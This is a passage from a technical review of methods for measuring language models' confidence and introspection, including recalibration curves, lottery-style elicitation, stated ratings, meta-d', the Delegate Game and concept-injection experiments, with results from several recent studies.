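The program accepted fewer answers as the threshold rose, while the models' own choices hardly changed. Recalibration was essential, because applying the 75% threshold to the raw probabilities scored worse than rejecting every answer.

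The curves did not always transfer between datasets. Those fitted to TriviaQA gave probabilities that were too high for PopQA, where the program accepted 29% of answers at the 75% threshold and again did worse than if it had rejected every answer. Curves fitted to PopQA gave probabilities that were too low for TriviaQA. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) likewise found that curves fitted to mathematics questions transferred unevenly between datasets and models.

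For one model, OLMo 3 7B, Moon varied the number of marked answers. At the 75% threshold, with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, the average score per question was −0.042 with 100 marked answers, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540. In this case, 200 marked answers brought most of the benefit, but with 100 the model scored worse than if it had always abstained.

### Betting on an answer or on a lottery

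Economists can measure a person's confidence without marking any answers. They offer the person a choice between winning a prize if their answer is right and winning the same prize with a known probability x. Someone who bets on their answer when x is 60% but chooses the lottery when x is 80% is between 60% and 80% confident, and trying values in between narrows the range. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) used this method to measure how sure people were that their estimates were within three percentage points of the truth.

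A quicker version asks for the switching point directly. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), human participants stated a confidence c, and a computer drew a random number X between 0 and 1. If X was below c, they won $5 if their answer was right. Otherwise, they won $5 with probability X. For someone whose real chance of being right is p, the chance of winning is:

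p × c + (1 − c²)/2

The chance of winning is highest at c = p. With p = 0.7, an honest report gives a 74.5% chance of winning, and claiming certainty gives 70%. Both bets have the same prize, so a person's attitude to risk should not affect the choice. However, *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) points out that people can find the rule confusing, which adds noise to their reports.

The exact test, in which a language model chooses between a bet on its own answer and a lottery with stated odds, appears to be untried. Several experiments come close:

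- *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) had models choose between a lottery with odds in numbers and one with odds in words. This measures what the words mean to a model, not how sure it is of an answer.
- In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked fictional coins on their judgments. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and small bets much less often. A stake can therefore rank judgments, but it isn't a probability.
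- In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models could accept or decline contracts. The researchers took the models' stated chances of success as given and used their decisions to work out their attitude to risk.
- *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked for fair betting odds. GPT-4o gave 1:1 odds for 55% of its answers, and for two of the three models the odds had no significant relation to accuracy.

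Moon's experiment is the closest, because the prompt offered a fixed reward, t, for abstaining. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions. Instead, the abstention rate changed by less than one percentage point when the option "I abstain" was spelled out, and fell by 5.5 points when it wasn't. One version of OLMo 3 made contradictory decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low reward but answering at a higher one, so those questions had no single reward at which the model switched from answering to abstaining.

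Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold t. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. A model that switched gradually from answering to abstaining around the right point could score about 0.2. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on its own answers rose by only 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

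GPT-4o abstained more often when its instructions set a higher threshold, so it might do better with lotteries, but it is unclear whether a fictional prize motivates a model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that assumes nothing about a model's preferences. Models gave the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, made a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability included all the information the model used, adding the decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. Adding it did improve them, though only slightly for the strongest models, so the models had some information that their stated probabilities left out.

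Even if a model handled lotteries perfectly, its choices would reveal only its own belief. If it switched at 90% on answers that are right 70% of the time, its choices would reflect that belief accurately, but it would be overconfident. Someone would still have to mark some answers to detect the overconfidence.

### Asking for a number

Asking the model to state its confidence along with its answer requires no extra request and no token probabilities. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six recent models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only 15 to 28 different values, and the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the replies.

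| Model | Most common rating | Share of replies | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Gemini gave two thirds of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those were right. Recalibration can replace each 100 with 79%, but it can't rank the answers within that group. Token probabilities and comparisons can separate answers that share a rating.

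*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with the token probabilities of their chosen options on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The token probabilities predicted whether answers were correct with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and the questions, and the stated ratings did so with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68. Kumaran also showed each model its answer again and let it keep or withdraw it. In most cases, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, so they seem to reflect how ready a model is to commit to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct.

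Token probabilities are not always better than stated confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports a test in which about 32% of answers were right, but the average stated confidence was 91% and the average probability from a yes-no question was 85%. Both signals needed a large correction, and neither ranked the answers well, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.67 respectively.

### Meta-d' and the 0–20 scale

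Dai and Wang also tested other scales and concluded that 0–20 works better than 0–100. They based this on meta-d', a measure from research on how well people judge their own decisions.

Suppose a person decides whether each of many patterns leans left or right, and rates their confidence each time. Their d' measures how well they tell left from right. An ideal observer with the same d', who bases each rating on the same evidence as the decision, would give higher ratings to correct decisions than to wrong ones by a predictable amount. Meta-d' is the d' this observer would need to match the person's ratings. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the decisions, and 0.5 means they reflect only half the sensitivity.

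The ratio is useful because people who are better at a task usually also find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Dividing by d' is meant to remove this advantage, although Servajean and Servajean note that recent studies question whether it fully does. The ratio also needs a lot of data. *METASIGNAL* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) simulated 800 decisions by an observer whose ratings used all the evidence, and estimated the ratio at 0.955 when its true value was 1.

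In Dai and Wang's comparison of rating scales, all seven models had a higher M-ratio with 0–20 than with 0–100, by 0.03 to 0.08. The M-ratio was lowest with 0–5. Restricting the scale to 60–100 also lowered it, because the models kept giving ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. With an unusual scale of 3–38, up to 21% of the ratings were clearly outside the range.

But these ratios don't have their usual meaning. Cacioli argues that meta-d' requires a decision between two alternatives, such as left or right. Open-ended questions have no such decision, so a researcher has to calculate both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio is then close to 1 by construction, and departures from 1 mostly reflect unequal spreads. Dai and Wang used four-option and open-ended questions and calculated both quantities from how often right and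 wrong answers received high confidence.

Their meta-d' is therefore closer to an ordinary d' for self-assessment, with a fixed cut-off at 90% or 95% of the scale. At the 90% cut-off, only a 10 counts as high confidence on the 0–10 scale, while every rating from 91 up counts on the 0–100 scale. The benefit of the 0–20 scale is also small. GPT-5.2's meta-d' rose from 1.84 to 1.92, which would raise its predicted forced-choice accuracy from 90% to 91%. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but it doesn't replace recalibration.

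For open-ended questions, Cacioli instead measures how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. On trivia questions, answer probabilities reduced this uncertainty by 30% for the base version of Llama 3 8B and by 15% for Gemma 2 9B. Like meta-d', this measures discrimination, not calibration.

### Which method for which purpose

The table compares the number of extra requests for 1,000 answers. The lottery figure assumes four choices per answer. Each choice halves the remaining range, so four choices locate the switching point to within about six percentage points.

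| Method | Extra requests | Needs token probabilities | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0 | No | Many tied ratings |
| Probability of "yes" | 1,000, or 2,000 with both option orders | Yes | Lean towards yes or no |
| Comparisons between questions | 5,000 to 15,000 | No | Scores have no fixed zero |
| Lottery | 4,000 | No | Untested on a model's own answers |

Reviewing the most doubtful answers first requires only a ranking, so no answers need to be marked right or wrong beforehand. The probability of "yes" is a good first choice because a constant lean toward "yes" or "no" doesn't affect the order. If the service hides token probabilities, comparisons are the best alternative to asking the model to state its confidence as a number, provided the answers are worth the extra requests.

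Abstaining at a set risk requires marked answers but not necessarily a probability for each answer. To keep errors to at most 5% of accepted answers, an evaluator can choose a cut-off on one marked sample and test it on another. Even if the test finds no errors, it must include 59 accepted answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If the cut-off accepts only 17% of answers, the second marked sample must contain about 350 answers. Telling the model to abstain below a stated confidence takes less work, but the stated number had little effect on the small models in Moon's study.

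To tell a user how likely an answer is to be right, an evaluator needs a curve fitted to answers from the same model, prompt and kind of question, and has to recheck it whenever one of these changes. The estimate is more precise when more marked answers have similar scores. If 80 out of 100 such answers were right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. If 20 out of 25 were right, it is about 16 points, so the true rate could easily be 65% or 95%.

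## Checking that the answer reflects the model's own state

A model can judge its answers well without using any information about itself. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Someone who can tell easy questions from hard ones, but has never seen the model's answers, could rank those answers by question difficulty and get an AUROC of 0.74. Within either group, the same ranking would be no better than chance.

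Both question formats have this confound. A model can say its answer is wrong whenever the question looks obscure, and when asked to choose between two of its answers, it can pick the one to the easier question. GPT-4o's comparisons came within 2.1 points of its direct ratings even when it saw only the questions.

### Controls for difficulty

The simplest control is to compare only answers to equally hard questions. An evaluator can group questions by how many people, or how many other models, get them right, and calculate the AUROC within each group. If the AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.5, the model's confidence reflected only difficulty.

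A second control is another model. According to Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than any equally cheap process available to a third party. One comparison is not enough, because one model may simply be the better judge. It is safer to have two models judge both their own and each other's answers, as in this invented example:

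| AUROC | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by A | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Judged by B | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The models average 0.79 on their own answers and 0.73 on each other's, an advantage of 0.06 for judging their own. Comparing these averages cancels out any general difference in the judges' skill or in how easy the two sets of answers are to judge. The advantage can also be negative, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment with medical images, where models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models.

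Studies disagree on whether models have this kind of privileged access. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no evidence of privileged access in 21 open models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found it in leading models, but success on one task did not reliably carry over to others.

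A third control is a simple classifier that is given only the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used one to re-examine a study in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. The labels described how strongly a model held to a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B had predicted one set of three labels with 46% accuracy. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%. The equivalent for self-assessment is to train a classifier to predict a model's errors from the questions, then check whether adding the model's own confidence improves the prediction.

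### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) measured confidence through a decision instead of a rating. The method comes from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or leaves it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when it is more than 60% sure, just as it would if the alternative were a lottery with a 60% chance of winning.

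Ackerman tested 17 models on science questions and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He had already recorded which questions each model got right outside the game. To control for difficulty, he used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third quantity predicts about both:

partial correlation = (r_dc − r_dx × r_cx) / √((1 − r_dx²)(1 − r_cx²))

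Here d is the decision to answer, c is whether the model had been right before, and x is a cue such as the length of the question. If d and c have a correlation of 0.4 and each has a correlation of 0.5 with x, the partial correlation between d and c, controlling for x, is only 0.2.

The cues included the topic, the question's length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what share of college-educated people would know the answer.

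With these cues removed, the correlation between decisions and earlier correctness was never above 0.3. Many models had a significant correlation on some question sets, but few had one on all four. Newer models generally did better. A second analysis replaced correctness with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the answer options. The best model's correlation was then nearly 0.5, so its decisions were more closely related to its own uncertainty than to its correctness.

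The difficulty cues often predicted the decisions as well as the models' own uncertainty did, or better. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean poor sensitivity, because the correlation also depends on the criterion. Suppose a model is wrong on half the questions and delegates 20% of all questions, each of which it would have got wrong. Its correlation is 0.5, even if it ranks its answers perfectly and just sets its threshold for answering too low. OpenAI's models were nearly always too ready to answer, which may explain GPT-5's weak result.

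The control for difficulty may also remove too much. A model might guess how many people know a fact from how familiar the fact is to the model itself. If so, controlling for that guess removes some real self-knowledge. But Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may also have missed some difficulty cues. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made good use of what it knew, raising the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual questions.

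### Injecting a concept

In tests of self-assessment, researchers know whether an answer is right, but not what state the model was in when it gave it. Concept injection avoids this problem because the researchers alter the state themselves. Lindsey (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method, a form of activation steering, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To inject "all capitals", for example, he used the difference between a model's activations on text in capitals and on ordinary text. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

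At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The models often reported the injection at the start of their reply, before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept to them.

Replacing the false-alarm rate of 0 with 0.5/100 gives a d' of 1.73 and a c of +1.71 for these results. The d' is rough because it depends on that replacement and because the 20% excludes trials in which a model detected an injection but named the wrong concept. The positive c indicates a strong lean towards answering no, the opposite of Gemma's lean when it checks its trivia answers.

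### How a push towards yes can look like detection

Calculating d' removes a constant bias towards answering yes, because that bias affects trials with and without an injection equally, but it does not remove a bias towards yes caused by the injection itself, which is present only in the trials with an injection.

Suppose a model's log odds of saying yes are −5 (a probability of 0.7%), and any injection adds 4 to them on every question. The probability of yes rises to 27%, and d' is about 1.9, although the model has detected nothing. Counting yes answers to unrelated questions can miss this shift. If the log odds of yes to "Is the Earth flat?" rise from −12 to −8, the model still says no more than 99.9% of the time.

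In the second version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, from March 2026, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) measured the log odds of Llama 3.1 8B answering yes. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and also asked it factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection shifted the log odds of yes almost identically for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 between the shifts. In this model, the general push towards yes fully explains the apparent detection. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar push in other open models.

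### When the model has to compare or choose

The first version of the paper by Hahami and colleagues already included several tasks in which Llama had to choose. The right-hand column averages over all the layers and injection strengths they tried:

| Task | Chance | Best setting | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an injection and name the concept | 0% | 20% | 3% |
| Choose between "injected" and "not injected" | 50% | 60% | 20% |
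| Pick the concept from two options | 50% | 56% | 24% |
| Pick the concept from ten options | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Classify the strength in four categories | 25% | 70% | 18% |

The averages are below chance at least partly because incoherent replies counted as failures. The best results are also unreliable, since the highest of many scores is likely to be partly due to luck. Even so, accuracy at choosing between concepts was barely above chance, so a forced choice does not automatically reveal hidden knowledge.

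The 70% score for strength, which Hahami and colleagues took as their main positive result, is weak evidence. Every injection in that setting had a strength of 9, so the right answer was always "moderate". A model that tended to answer "moderate" would have scored well without detecting anything.

The second version has better tests. In one, the researchers injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, and Llama had to identify the stronger injection. Its accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and Llama had to pick that sentence. Its accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. These scores correspond to a d' of about 1.3 and 2.9, respectively, if the usual assumptions hold. A general push towards yes can't produce them, because the replies were sentence numbers and the prompts presupposed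 that an injection had happened.

Llama could locate injected concepts only when Hahami and colleagues injected them in the first few of its 32 layers. When they injected concepts in layers 11 to 20, it did no better than chance. After an injection in layer 2, all the attention components in the next layer, which let the model draw on earlier words, responded most strongly to the altered sentence. The model needed many more layers to turn that signal into a reply, and late injections left too few. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model relies on ordinary text processing rather than a special mechanism for introspection.

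### Separating detection from a push towards yes

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts and two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their true false-alarm rates could be as high as 10% and 6%.

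They then asked the altered models questions to which the answer should be no. In one, they showed the model a conversation with a *different* model and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, the models said yes to this about as often as they did about themselves, so their reports at those layers probably reflect only a push towards yes. At other layers, they said yes much more often about themselves than about the other model.

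Some push towards yes remained even at these better layers. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of its replies that it could feel hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. The comparison is imperfect because a model may start closer to yes on one question than on another, and an equal push would then produce different percentages.

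The token probabilities give stronger evidence. On ordinary factual questions, injection made these models less likely to answer yes, unlike the smaller Llama. On the question about injected thoughts, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, even in trials where the model answered no.

Lederman and Mahowald first interpreted the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as a sign of direct access to internal states, but they lost confidence in this after further tests. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it also reported few injections at the early layers. With a short prompt, reports about the other model became more frequent, though often still less frequent than the model's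 reports about itself.

The models were much worse at naming the concept than at reporting an injection. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Stopping the injection before the reply began hardly changed how often Qwen reported one, but for injections at middle and late layers, it made Qwen mention the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

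### Token probabilities behind a "no"

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model therefore had to rely on what its earlier activations had left behind. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so sampled answers would almost always deny the injection. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

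The document lowered the threshold and also raised sensitivity. If we treat the probabilities as false-alarm and hit rates, d' rises from 0.1 to 2.2. But the effect of a prompt differed greatly between models. The same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy on trials with and without an injection from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

On factual questions with a clear answer, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence against a general push toward "yes" than it seems. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is an increase of 4.4 in the log odds, and the same increase would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%, which is also a change of less than 0.2 points. On questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability rose by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it rose more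 than on the question about injection.

Asking the model to choose among concepts avoids this problem. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues listed nine concepts in shuffled order and measured the probability the model gave to each concept's number. With the best of 24 prompts, these probabilities identified the injected concept almost every time when it was "programming", 89% of the time when it was "death" and 86% when it was "truth", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". Neither a push towards yes nor random noise can explain these successes. However, the researchers took the probabilities from a layer near the end of the network, and the information faded in the last layers, so the model's actual replies would be less accurate. The injected concept may also simply have stayed active and made its entry in the list stand out, without the model representing that anyone had injected it.

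### A default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, which leaned strongly towards yes about its trivia answers, comes to report injections. They used a tool that splits a model's activations into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. One group of features, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" and is most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, each of which weakly suppresses the gates. If their combined suppression is strong enough, the model no longer gives its default answer of "no".

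Two interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Removing the features that most directly promoted "yes" made no clear difference.

They also tested whether the patterns for some concepts simply push the model towards answering "yes". If so, injecting the reverse of such a pattern should push it towards "no". They took the difference between two concepts that the model usually detected and injected it in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

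The default "no" seems to come from training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The model also began to distinguish injected trials from normal ones at this stage, so the training affected sensitivity as well as the criterion.

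Training may also hide some of what a model could report. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The new rates give a d' of 1.8, but this may not be an improvement, because the original d' was about 1.3 if the true false-alarm rate was 0.5% and about 2.1 if it was 0.05%. There is clearer evidence that Gemma has sensitivity it doesn't normally use, because a small addition to its activations, trained on other concepts, raised detection by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

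### What a change of format can and cannot explain

A push towards yes explains the smaller Llama's yes-no reports, and the larger models' reports at the layers where they said the same about another model. It doesn't explain how Llama found the altered sentence among ten, or how one concept among nine could be identified from Qwen's probabilities. According to Macar and colleagues, Godet found both effects in Mistral 22B. Injection pushed the model's answers to unrelated questions towards yes, but it still did better than chance on a detection task that didn't use yes-no answers.

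Changing the question format doesn't show whether a model detects the injection itself or just something unusual, because an unusual sentence would also stand out in a forced choice. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this with a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, which makes its state unusual without directly altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models still couldn't tell prompt manipulation from injection.

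That failure is also inconclusive. Llama favoured the answer "injection" and Qwen favoured "no intervention". A strong preference for one option can hide sensitivity, just as a bias towards yes can. Token probabilities might still differ between the two kinds of trial.

### Why detecting an injection is not judging an answer

An injection adds an artificial pattern that doesn't fit the conversation, but a wrong answer usually comes from normal processing, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. A model could therefore report every injection and still endorse all its errors. Conversely, a model could judge its answers well by evaluating them separately after writing them, as Gemma seems to do, without being able to detect changes to its activations. Gemma also leans in opposite directions on the two tasks, so a criterion measured with one question can't be assumed for the other.

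A closer test of self-assessment would alter the model's internal confidence signal while keeping the question and the answer the same. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar when they steered Gemma's confidence, which changed how often it abstained. Also asking the reversed question, "Is this answer wrong?", would distinguish a change in confidence from a push towards answering yes.
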